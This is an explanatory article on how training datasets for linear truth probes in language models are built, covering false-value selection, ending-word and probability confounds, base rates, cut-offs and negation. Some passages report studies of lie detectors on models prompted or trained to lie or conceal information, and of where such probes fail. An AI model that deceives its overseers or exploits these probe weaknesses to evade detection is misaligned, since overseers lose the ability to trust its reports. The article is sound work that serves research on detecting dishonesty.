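The simplest way to pick a false value is to draw uniformly from the list of possible values, so that Nauru comes up as often as China. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) does this in a toy world where every subject has exactly one correct attribute. The paper uses artificial data because truth in natural text tends to correlate with style, topic and frequency. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) still uses the row swap, which gives a subject the true value of another subject in the same relation. Marks and Tegmark's city statements use frequency-matched draws, so common countries come up more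 often. A dataset builder can also use a near miss, a wrong value that is plausible for that particular subject.

| Method | Possible result for Baghdad | What else sets the false class apart |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | "... is in Nauru" | Too many rare values; very improbable text |
| Row swap or frequency-matched draw | "... is in China" | Slightly too few common values; improbable text |
| Near miss | "... is in Iran" | Values that seem plausible, sometimes more so than the truth |

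### The ending-word problem

Suppose a table lists 1,000 cities in 100 countries. China has 300 of the cities, and the other 99 countries have about seven each. The builder writes one true and one false statement per city, so 300 true statements end in "China".

With uniform draws, a Chinese city can never receive China as its wrong country, and each of the other 700 cities receives it with probability 1/99:

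700 × 1/99 ≈ 7 false statements ending in "China"

300 / (300 + 7) ≈ 98% of statements ending in "China" are true.

A classifier that labels every statement ending in "China" as true and all others as false would correctly label about 300 true statements and 993 false ones, or 65 per cent of the 2,000 statements, without any information about where the cities are.

With frequency-matched draws, each of the 700 other cities receives China with probability 0.30:

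700 × 0.30 = 210 false statements ending in "China"

300 / (300 + 210) ≈ 59% of statements ending in "China" are true.

The imbalance is much smaller but remains, because the program has to redraw whenever it draws the correct country. Without redraws, another 300 × 0.30 = 90 statements would end in "China", making the two classes equal, but these statements would place Chinese cities in China and be labelled "false". In general, if a value makes up a share s of the true statements, about 1/(2 − s) of the statements ending in it are true. For a country with a tenth of the cities, about 53 per cent are true, which is hardly a problem.

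Marks and Tegmark matched how often each value appears in true and false statements, so that statements ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. Swapping in the value from a random row would have worked about as well, because a random row contains "China" 30 per cent of the time. Azaria and Mitchell's rule is to draw again when the new value matches the original. Statements ending in "China" do become disproportionately true if a builder reduces the column to a list of distinct values and draws from that list, because "China" is then no more likely to be drawn than any other value.

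The imbalance affects a probe because the model's activations encode the ending word. If "China" adds a vector c to an activation, the difference-of-means direction contains c multiplied by the share of true statements ending in "China" minus the share of false ones. That difference is 0.300 − 0.007 = 0.293 with uniform draws and 0.300 − 0.210 = 0.090 with frequency-matched draws. A statement ending in "China" therefore gets a higher score whatever the city, though the increase is smaller with frequency-matched draws.

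The builder could remove the remaining imbalance by shuffling the country column so that no city keeps its own country. If 300 of 1,000 cities are in China, the 300 copies of "China" go to 300 of the 700 other cities. Each country then appears at the end of as many false statements as true ones. This is possible as long as no country has more than half of the cities.

Garg's text-only classifiers can reveal this kind of leak. Their accuracy, the wording-only floor, was 46 per cent for the city statements and 53 per cent for the row-swapped company statements, neither clearly different from guessing. The floor was 65 per cent for the Spanish translations, but that set is small and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 52 to 76. Random translations can also mix parts of speech. If the program translates "imaginar" as "neighbor", it pairs a verb with a noun, and a model could detect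 the mismatch from grammar alone. Drawing each false translation from words of the same part of speech would avoid this.

### False statements as improbable text

Matching the endings perfectly still leaves a second confound, the probability of the statement. However common "China" is as an ending, a model given "The city of Baghdad is in" assigns a much higher probability to "Iraq". The log probability of a statement is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The true and false statements about Baghdad are identical up to the country, so nearly all of the difference in their log probabilities comes from that word.

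The table below shows Marks and Tegmark's correlations between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities for the two affirmative sets and their negated versions. The last column converts each correlation into the accuracy of a crude classifier that labels the more probable half of the statements true.

| Statements | Correlation with truth | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
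| Spanish words | 0.95 | almost 100% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 | 3% |

The accuracies are estimates that assume equal numbers of true and false statements, and log probabilities that are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes. With a correlation of r, the class averages are 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies a share Φ(r/√(1 − r²)) of the statements correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The real distributions surely don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a probe could still do very well on the affirmative sets by detecting probable text, and it would then fail badly on the negated ones.

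The correlations turn negative because "not" reverses the truth of a statement but has little effect on which words the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still ranks "France" as the most probable country, even though "France" makes the statement false.

Azaria and Mitchell, by contrast, say sentence probability is only a weak signal of truth, since it also depends on sentence length and word frequency. Both findings can be right, because Azaria and Mitchell's dataset mixes many sentence types, whereas a single template holds the length and most of the words constant. To try to cancel out the effects of length and word frequency, they also compared the probability of each statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that", and chose the label with the higher one. With OPT-6.7B, this method was right 56 per cent of the time on average,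 ranging from 49 per cent for animals to 69 per cent for companies. Their best probe on the same model averaged 71 per cent, so it must have used more than this comparison.

### A control set of likely and unlikely text

Marks and Tegmark built a separate dataset, called "likely", to test how far a representation of probable text could explain their results. They used LLaMA-13B to generate passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token as the final one. Removing passages with special tokens left 10,000 texts. One of the unlikely texts is a question about the Django software framework that breaks off at the word "together".

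Probes trained on this set classify the Spanish words well but do worse than chance where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The results are less clear-cut in Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment, which scores, from 0 to about 1, how far a direction moves the model's answer about a Spanish word. They also ran the experiment in reverse, subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements. The difference-of-means directions scored as follows.

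| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In LLaMA-2-70B, the direction from likely text was better than the direction from city statements at making the model treat false statements as true (0.68 versus 0.58), but much worse at making it treat true statements as false. Directions found by logistic regression on the same texts had little effect in the 13B model (0.05 and 0.08) and a moderate effect in the 70B model (0.18 and 0.46).

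Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction worked because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish set. That seems plausible, but repeating the intervention on negated statements would be more informative, because a push towards "probable" should then move the answer the wrong way.

The control has another weakness. A model's 100th choice for the next token is often ungrammatical or off topic, but "China" is a grammatical and relevant ending for a sentence about a city. A probe trained on "likely" may therefore learn to detect broken text instead of implausible facts. Its failure on some truth datasets is good evidence that general text probability doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't rule out a narrower feature, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". Marks and Tegmark consider this kind of association as an intermediate stage between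 surface features and truth.

### Making the false answer the probable one

A more direct check is to test a truth probe where false answers are more probable than true ones. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues prompted the model with a series of wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. For the next question, the model then assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one.

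On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words had an AUROC of 0.982, and the version adapted to chat format had an AUROC of 1.000. The negated statements probably account for much of this performance. Truth correlates positively with probability in one half of the training data and negatively in the other, so a probe that relied on probability would misclassify many of its training statements.

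Several probes with other training data did far worse. One, trained on almost 130,000 chat responses that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt, scored 0.639. Another had an AUROC of 0.399, below chance. Its training data contain no false statements. Instead, its builders took true scientific facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and put an instruction to be honest or dishonest in front of them. This avoids having to choose falsehoods, but the probe has to learn truth from a difference in instructions.

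A probe can pass the test and still be confounded. The probe that scored 0.982 here scored 0.070 when truth and obedience to instructions conflicted.

### Near misses

One can also make the false training statements more plausible from the start. Servedio and colleagues did this for five of Azaria and Mitchell's topics using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

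For each true statement, the program substitutes each of the other values in the column and uses the model under study to compute the perplexity of each resulting statement. It keeps the false statements whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one. If the true statement has a perplexity of 20, for instance, the false ones must be below 22. The program then picks one of these at random, favoring the more probable ones. In the finished dataset, false statements often have a lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe can no longer do well just by labeling probable text as true.

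The table shows average accuracies over the five topics, at the layer that worked best for each model on the original statements.

| False statements in training | False statements in test | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row swaps | Row swaps | 83% | 72% |
| Row swaps | Near misses | 74% | 65% |
| Near misses | Near misses | 77% | 64% |

Probe accuracy dropped by seven to nine points when the test falsehoods became plausible, even though Servedio and colleagues had kept only facts that the model seemed to know. Some of the original accuracy therefore probably came from falsehoods that were too easy to detect. For animals, accuracy in LLaMA-2-7B dropped 20 points, from 79 to 58 per cent, though few animal sentences passed the filter. Most of the accuracy remained, however, which would be unlikely if the probes detected only improbable text. Servedio and colleagues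 also conclude that the probes can tolerate a change in perplexity between training and test data.

The case for training on near misses is weaker. It raised accuracy by three points in LLaMA-2-7B at layer 16 but did not raise it in OPT-6.7B, and at layer 24 of LLaMA-2-7B it lowered accuracy from 71 to 64 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the near-miss set for LLaMA-2-7B has only 1,570 sentences, while the original topics have 5,472. Training on an equally small set of row swaps would show whether the plausibility of the falsehoods or the amount of data made the difference.

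Near misses can also bring back the ending-word problem. Servedio and colleagues noticed that models assign a low perplexity to certain values whatever the subject is. If China were the wrong country with the lowest perplexity for all 700 cities outside it, the dataset would have 700 false statements ending in "China" and 300 true ones, so the word would be a sign of falsehood. The wrong values with the lowest perplexity also differ between models, so the builder has to generate a new dataset for each model. A value chosen as a plausible error is also more likely to be correct by accident, especially for inventors who lived in several countries.

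Other datasets choose plausible falsehoods by different means. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions, targets "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that are likely under the distribution of a model's training text. These are very different from falsehoods made by random swaps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) mixes methods across datasets, with random attribute replacements in one and generated answers that are "convincing but false" in others. The variety should make it harder for a probe to depend on one type of falsehood. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* includes a dataset of replies that agree with a user's true or false claim. The dataset includes a pair of claims only if a very small model, with half a billion parameters, judged both correctly. This makes it likely that larger models know the facts, but it also favours obvious falsehoods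 rather than plausible ones.

Changes in plausibility can also affect true and false statements alike. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the statements in Azaria and Mitchell's collection in various ways and compared the change in a probe's AUROC with the change in average perplexity. It argues that a model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles familiar text. If so, balancing perplexity between the two classes is not enough, because a probe may still fail when all the statements are unusual.

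A probe trained on easy falsehoods can score plausible ones well above other false statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then tested claims that people once believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." These claims scored 0.43 on average after they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The fine-tuning had raised the score by only 0.05, so the claims must have scored about 0.38 before it.

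One explanation is that the probe partly tracks how likely a statement is to appear in text, a possibility Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that the model represents outdated scientific claims as less clearly false than "The city of Baghdad is in China." The training data is not enough to decide between these explanations, because nearly all of its false statements are like the Baghdad example.

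## The share of true statements in the training data

A table with 100 countries can supply 99 false statements for every true one, so the builder has to decide how many to keep. Most keep one false statement per true one, so half of the statements are true. When a procedure does not produce equal numbers of true and false statements, researchers adjust it. For example, Marks and Tegmark make each half of an "and" statement true with probability 1/√2, so that the whole statement is true half the time. They also discard surplus true claims from a human-labelled collection.

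Accuracy is easy to interpret when a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements. A random classifier then scores 50 per cent, as Azaria and Mitchell note. If 80 per cent of the statements were true, a classifier could score 80 per cent by labelling everything true. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which trains probes to detect invented references, gives this reason for cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one. How the share of true statements affects a probe's cut-off depends on whether the probe has an intercept, the constant b in w·x + b.

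### How the base rate moves the intercept

Suppose that the activations of true and false statements follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, as in Marks and Tegmark's proof about logistic regression. Let π be the share of true statements. Bayes' rule then gives

log [p(true | x) / p(false | x)] = log [p(x | true) / p(x | false)] + log [π / (1 − π)].

The middle term measures how much better the activation x fits the true class than the false one. It does not contain π, and with equal spreads it has the form w·x + b₀, which is zero halfway between the two class averages. The base rate therefore changes the intercept and leaves the direction w alone:

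b = b₀ + log [π / (1 − π)].

The added term is log 1 = 0 when the classes are equal in size and log 4 ≈ 1.39 when 80 per cent of the statements are true. In the second case, the probe assigns a 0.8 probability of being true to a statement whose activation is exactly halfway between the two class averages. This is correct if 80 per cent of new statements are also true, because such an activation is no evidence either way.

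If the share of true statements is π in the training data and π′ in use, one can correct the probe by adding log [π′ / (1 − π′)] − log [π / (1 − π)] to its log-odds. For example, suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements gives a statement a 0.30 probability of being true, and 95 per cent of the statements in use are true. The correction adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds, which rise from −0.85 to about 2.10, and the probability becomes 0.89.

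This correction assumes that the true statements a probe is applied to resemble the true ones it was trained on, and likewise for false statements. It also fits overlapping classes better than separable ones. A truth probe can often separate the classes perfectly. The position of the widest margin then depends on the statements nearest the boundary, not on how many statements each class has, so the real shift can be smaller than the formula predicts.

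Researchers who can't choose their base rate often weight the classes instead. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains probes on the intermediate answers of reasoning models, most of which are correct. It multiplies the training loss for correct answers by the ratio of incorrect to correct ones and by an adjustable factor. Without that factor, 80 true statements and 20 false ones give a weight of 0.25, so both classes count equally and the log-odds shift from the imbalance cancels (log 4 + log 0.25 = 0). Weighting doesn't add variety, though, because the probe is still trained on only 20 false statements.

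### Probes without an intercept

Marks and Tegmark centre their data by subtracting the average activation and leave out b, as Poulis and colleagues do. Such a probe scores zero at the average of all the activations, which is

μ = πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻ = μ⁻ + π(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

If a probe's cut-off is the mean of all its training activations, it lies halfway between the true and false averages when the two classes are equal in size. With 80 per cent true statements, it lies four fifths of the way from the false average to the true one, so the probe labels many true statements false. If the intercept is fitted instead, the same imbalance moves the cut-off towards the false statements.

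The table compares the two for bell-shaped score distributions whose averages are three standard deviations apart, when 80 per cent of the statements in both the training and test sets are true.

| Cut-off | True statements labelled true | False statements labelled false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the averages | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Logistic regression with an intercept | 98% | 85% | 95% |
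| Centred data, no intercept | 73% | 99% | 78% |

The centred probe does slightly worse than labelling every statement true, although the AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows. Poulis and colleagues evaluate their probes only by AUROC, so a misplaced cut-off could not affect their results.

Centring causes the same trouble at test time if the researcher subtracts the new dataset's own average. If 95 per cent of the new statements are true, the zero point is almost the same as the average of the true statements, and the probe in this example labels 44 per cent of the true statements false. Knowing the share of true statements can also help a competing method, which prompts a model to label statements. Marks and Tegmark used this knowledge to choose a cut-off that labelled half of the statements true, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

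### How unequal classes affect the direction

Having unequal numbers of true and false statements makes the difference of means noisier, because the mean of the smaller class is computed from few statements, but does not bias it. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of true and false statements. By this measure, 950 true statements and 50 false ones determine the direction about as precisely as 95 true and 95 false statements.

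No published study appears to have varied the share of true statements in a curated set, such as the city statements, and measured the effect on a supervised truth probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which aimed to compare types of probe. They trained probes on 113 classification datasets, including one about whether answers to science questions are correct, at 19 class ratios from 5 to 95 per cent. But they gave the test data the same ratio as the training data and scored the probes by AUROC, so their results could not show how a change in the base rate affects a cut-off.

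Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) provide more direct evidence for dishonesty in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They used MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with varying numbers of dishonest answers and either 340 honest answers or as many honest answers as dishonest ones. With one to ten dishonest answers, the larger honest set raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 across the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150, the gain was 0.007. The test set was balanced, and the linear probes used class weights.

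This is a reason not to discard data for the sake of balance, but it isn't evidence against balance itself, because the unequal sets were much larger. The extra data may also do some harm. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's parallel experiment on spam emails, probes trained with many ordinary emails caught slightly less spam in text messages when the false-alarm rate was fixed at 1 per cent. Doubling the number of spam examples by having a language model write more helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying the number by ten or more made the probes worse.

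Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, varied the share of correct statements for truth probes that learn without labels. These probes use pairs of prompts, and each pair presents a solution to a maths problem as true in one prompt and false in the other. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which the two prompts get confident and opposite scores. Another method takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

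With Llama 3.1 8B, both methods did clearly worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with half correct, or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising. Before fitting, they subtract the average activation of each kind of prompt to remove the effect of the words "true" and "false". If all the solutions are wrong, every prompt that calls one true is mistaken, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. They do not explain why performance fell only when every solution was correct. They also used the true labels to choose which end of each direction counts as true, so their results exclude the inverted predictions that a probe could give in practice.

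A harder test was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "x is larger than y" reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. At least in the larger model, labelled, balanced statements about numbers worked better as training data than unlabelled, one-sided data from the task itself.

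### Balance within each group

A dataset that is half true overall can still teach a probe to detect topic instead of truth. Suppose it has 1,000 statements about cities, 80 per cent of them true, and 1,000 about Spanish words, 20 per cent of them true. A classifier that uses only the topic can be 80 per cent accurate by labelling every city statement true and every Spanish one false. Cities make up 80 per cent of the true statements and 20 per cent of the false ones, so the difference of means contains 0.6 times the vector that marks the topic "cities".

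More generally, if a group makes up a share s of the dataset and a share π_g of its statements is true, the difference of means contains the group's vector multiplied by

s(π_g − π) / [π(1 − π)].

A topic does not affect the learned direction when its share of true statements matches that of the whole dataset. If both topics were 80 per cent true, only the cut-off would be wrong. That dataset is better for learning a direction than the one that is balanced overall but not within each topic. A researcher can move the cut-off afterwards, but removing a topic from the direction takes different training data.

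The same formula applies to sentence forms and answer values. If a builder negates only the true statements, every sentence with "not" is false, and the probe can learn to detect the word instead of truth. When the answers are countries, drawing them with matched frequencies for true and false statements largely solves the problem.

Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons are balanced between true and false overall, but not among statements that begin with the same number. The statement "x is larger than y" is true for exactly half of the 1,980 pairs they use, but 43 of the 44 statements that begin with "ninety-eight" are true, and none of the 44 that begin with "fifty-one" are. Garg trained a wording-only classifier on these statements, and its accuracy was 0.00 when tested on "x is smaller than y", where the pattern is reversed. On the same transfer test, Marks and Tegmark's probe scored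 0.07 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 for LLaMA-2-70B, so the smaller model's probe did little better than the wording-only classifier. Combining the two forms restores the balance, because "ninety-eight" then begins 44 true statements and 44 false ones.

There are too many combinations of topic, form and answer for a dataset builder to balance each one separately. Contrast pairs, in which each item appears once in a true statement and once in a false one with otherwise the same wording, balance topic and sentence form automatically. The builder then only needs to check the values that differ within each pair.

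### When falsehoods are rare

Few uses of a truth probe would involve equal numbers of true and false statements. Take a probe that catches 90 per cent of falsehoods and wrongly flags 10 per cent of truths, and apply it to 1,000 statements. If 500 are false, it flags 450 of them along with 50 true ones, so its precision, the share of flagged statements that really are false, is 450/500, or 90 per cent. If only 50 are false, it flags 45 of them and 95 true ones, and precision falls to 45/140, or 32 per cent. In general, with a catch rate r, a false-alarm rate f and a share q of false statements,

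precision = rq / [rq + f(1 − q)].

Nothing about the probe has changed, and its accuracy is still 90 per cent. Labelling everything true would now score 95.

A stricter cut-off raises precision, but the probe then misses more falsehoods. If the scores in both classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, the options for this probe look like this:

| Truths flagged | Falsehoods caught | Precision if 50% are false | Precision if 5% are false |
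|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| 1% | 59% | 98% | 76% |
| 0.23% | 39% | 99% | 90% |

The false-alarm rate depends on which truths the builder tests. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly when the comparison text was a random sample. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section titles. Random samples contain few section titles, so the neuron's responses to them barely lowered its score. A truth probe could look equally precise if its test set contained few of the truths it tends to wrongly flag.

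Researchers can avoid guessing the base rate by fixing the false-alarm rate. They score a set of ordinary, honest texts and set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1 per cent of them. This requires no false statements but many honest texts, because with only 100, a single text determines the cut-off. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set cut-offs this way for several lie detectors, including a probe trained on Azaria and Mitchell's facts. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. This measure does not depend on how common lies are.

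When a prompt told the model to lie, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and its AUROC 0.91. On models trained to conceal something, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, almost chance, while AUROC was still 0.75. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the cut-off was in the wrong place, because a detector with a moderate AUROC can miss most lies when false alarms have to be rare. If scores are normally distributed, for example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that flags 1 per cent of honest answers catches only about 9 per cent of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

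Small details of the procedure can also matter a great deal. The probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the calibration corrected, the catch rate on a role-playing dataset dropped from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

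Another option is to refit the cut-off on a few labelled examples from the new setting. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests this on probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough evidence to answer. In seven settings with base rates between 13 and 29 per cent, accuracy with the old cut-off was on average 0.23 lower than with the best possible one, and refitting on eight labelled videos recovered 93 per cent of that loss. However, the eight videos may have shown little more than which answer was more common. The probes' AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.76, and with bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.7 and a base rate of 20 per cent, the best cut-off is about 80 per cent accurate, the same as always answering "no".

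Correcting for the base rate isn't always enough. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes on medical answers written in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note or casual speech. Each fact has one correct and one wrong version, so the base rate is always one half. Yet a cut-off tuned on one style did not carry over to another, even where the probe's ranking of correct answers above wrong ones did. Azaria and Mitchell also had to raise their cut-off for model-generated sentences, although about half of those were true.

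## Negated, conjoined and disjoined statements

Nearly all of the sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset are affirmative, so testing their probes on a held-out topic could not show how the probes handle negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated statements from two of the topics and reversed the labels, so that "The earth orbits the sun" (true) became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" (false). The new sets are NegFacts, made from the scientific facts, and NegCompanies, with 550 statements about companies. About half of the statements in each are true.

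There is a philosophical reason for using negation. In formal models of belief, a person who has an opinion about a claim also has one about its negation, and the two opinions must be consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that if a probe measures what a language model believes, its readings for a statement and its negation should be consistent in roughly the same way.

### Accuracy on NegFacts and NegCompanies

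The test used LLaMA-30B and had two versions. In the first, the probes trained only on affirmative statements about topics other than the one being tested. The second version added the affirmative statements about the tested topic and the other negated set, so the probes tested on NegFacts had trained on all seven affirmative sets and NegCompanies.

| Test set | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
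|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other affirmative topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| NegFacts | Other affirmative topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| NegFacts | All affirmative topics and NegCompanies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other affirmative topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| NegCompanies | Other affirmative topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| NegCompanies | All affirmative topics and NegFacts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

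A misplaced cut-off is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 37 per cent. If the scores of true and false statements have similarly shaped distributions and the true ones tend to be higher, accuracy on a balanced set is at least 50 per cent wherever the cut-off is. The probes must therefore have tended to score false negations above true ones. This inversion was only partial. If "doesn't" had no effect on a probe's scores, the probe would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so an accuracy of 82 per cent on the originals would become 18 per cent on the negations.

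The 53 to 60 per cent in the second version is harder to interpret, because it could come from a poor ranking or from a decent ranking with a bad cut-off. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. They also expect that training on more negated examples would produce better probes. Their training data had very few: the seven affirmative sets contain 16,084 sentences, so NegCompanies made up only 3.3 per cent of the total. Training on the affirmative originals of the test statements may even have made the probes worse, because a probe that has learned to connect a sentence about the earth orbiting the sun with the label "true" will get the negated version wrong.

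### A feature that reverses under "not"

Marks and Tegmark made negated versions of both their tables. The set neg_cities uses the template "The city of [city] is not in [country]", and neg_sp_en_trans uses "The Spanish word '[Spanish word]' does not mean '[English word]'." Negating a template is easier than negating varied scientific facts, because the builder decides only once where "not" goes. The negated labels are as accurate as the originals, since each error carries over with its label flipped. If a table wrongly labels "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan" as false, the negated set will wrongly label "The city of Hyderabad is not in Pakistan" as true.

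The label of an affirmative city statement depends only on whether the city is in the named country. With the negated statements added, each city-country pair appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the pair alone no longer predicts the label.

Marks and Tegmark explain why probes fail on negations by supposing that a model represents both truth and "close association". The second feature is high for "Paris" and "France" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

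| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 |

Let g be the strength of the truth feature in the activations and a the strength of association. The difference of means is then (2g, 2a) for the affirmative statements and (2g, −2a) for the negated ones. The cosine similarity between these two directions is

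(g² − a²) / (g² + a²).

If the model represents only association, the cosine is −1 and a probe trained on affirmative statements gets every negation wrong. If the two features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular and the probe performs at chance on negations. As truth becomes stronger than association, the cosine approaches 1 and the probe works on both affirmative and negated statements.

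Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations layer by layer and compared the direction separating true from false affirmative statements with the direction separating true from false negated ones. The two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. One interpretation they offer is that the model first represents something like association and only later computes a more abstract property that applies to both sets of statements.

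### Training on both polarities

If this account is right, adding the negated statements to the training data should help even though they contain no new facts. The two differences of means average to (2g, 0), so only the truth component remains. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the affirmative city statements alone and on both sets together, and average accuracy on their other datasets was higher with both. Most of the gain came from the negated statements about Spanish words. On its own, this result shows little more than that a probe classifies sentences containing "not" more accurately after training on such sentences.

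Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment on the Spanish words is stronger evidence because all of its test sentences are affirmative. The scores below are for the logistic-regression directions, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change in the model's answer).

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
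| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The difference-of-means directions also improved, most in LLaMA-2-70B, where the score for making false statements count as true rose from 0.58 to 0.81. Association and truth go together in affirmative sentences, so removing association from the direction had no obvious advantage. The scores rose anyway, which suggests that the model's answer depends more on truth than on association.

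But the evidence isn't entirely consistent. Combining opposite number comparisons in the same way made the interventions less effective in LLaMA-2-13B. In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-of-means probe trained on both city sets was a poor classifier, although its direction worked well in the interventions. Marks and Tegmark don't explain either result.

Adding negated statements to the training data can only stop a probe from relying on features whose relationship to truth reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements still failed when von Klinski and colleagues tested it on cases where truth conflicted with obedience to instructions, because obedience does not vary in the city and Spanish statements used for training.

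### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger and colleagues turned the failure on negations into a description of how models represent truth. They propose that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, a plane inside the much larger space of activations. The activation of a statement is approximately

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which works for both polarities. The vector t_P is a polarity-dependent direction, which separates true from false statements in opposite ways depending on whether they contain a negation.

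For affirmative statements, p = 1 and the two terms combine into τ(t_G + t_P). For negated statements they combine into τ(t_G − t_P). Each polarity therefore has its own truth direction:

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a truth direction t_A, which combines a general part, t_G, with a part that depends on polarity, t_P. Affirmative statements alone are not enough to separate the two. Negated statements provide a second direction, t_N, which makes it possible to calculate t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2.

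The product τ·p is +1 for "The city of Paris is in France" and also for "The city of Paris is not in France", because the second statement is both false and negated. These values match the association column above, so on simple sets of this kind, t_P and Marks and Tegmark's "close association" are mathematically the same. But the model might represent how strongly two names go together, or whether the sentence would be true without its "not". Affirmative and negated versions of randomly swapped facts cannot distinguish these two interpretations. A statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might, because it is false even though the names are closely associated.

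The formula also shows how many negated statements a training set needs. If a share ν of the statements is negated, and half of each polarity is true, the difference of means points along

t_G + (1 − 2ν)·t_P.

The polarity-dependent part disappears only when half the statements are negated (ν = 1/2). When 3.3 per cent are negated, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on NegFacts, 93 per cent of it remains. Their probes were neural networks, which could learn a separate rule for negated sentences, but 550 examples from one topic are not much to learn it from.

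Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. In their conference abstract, they report that a classifier based on the general direction detects simple falsehoods with 95 per cent accuracy, 12 points better than an earlier approach. For lies told in conversation, they give 82 per cent in the abstract, 95 per cent in their online summary and 93.8 per cent in the slides for their talk, so the lowest figure looks like the outlier.

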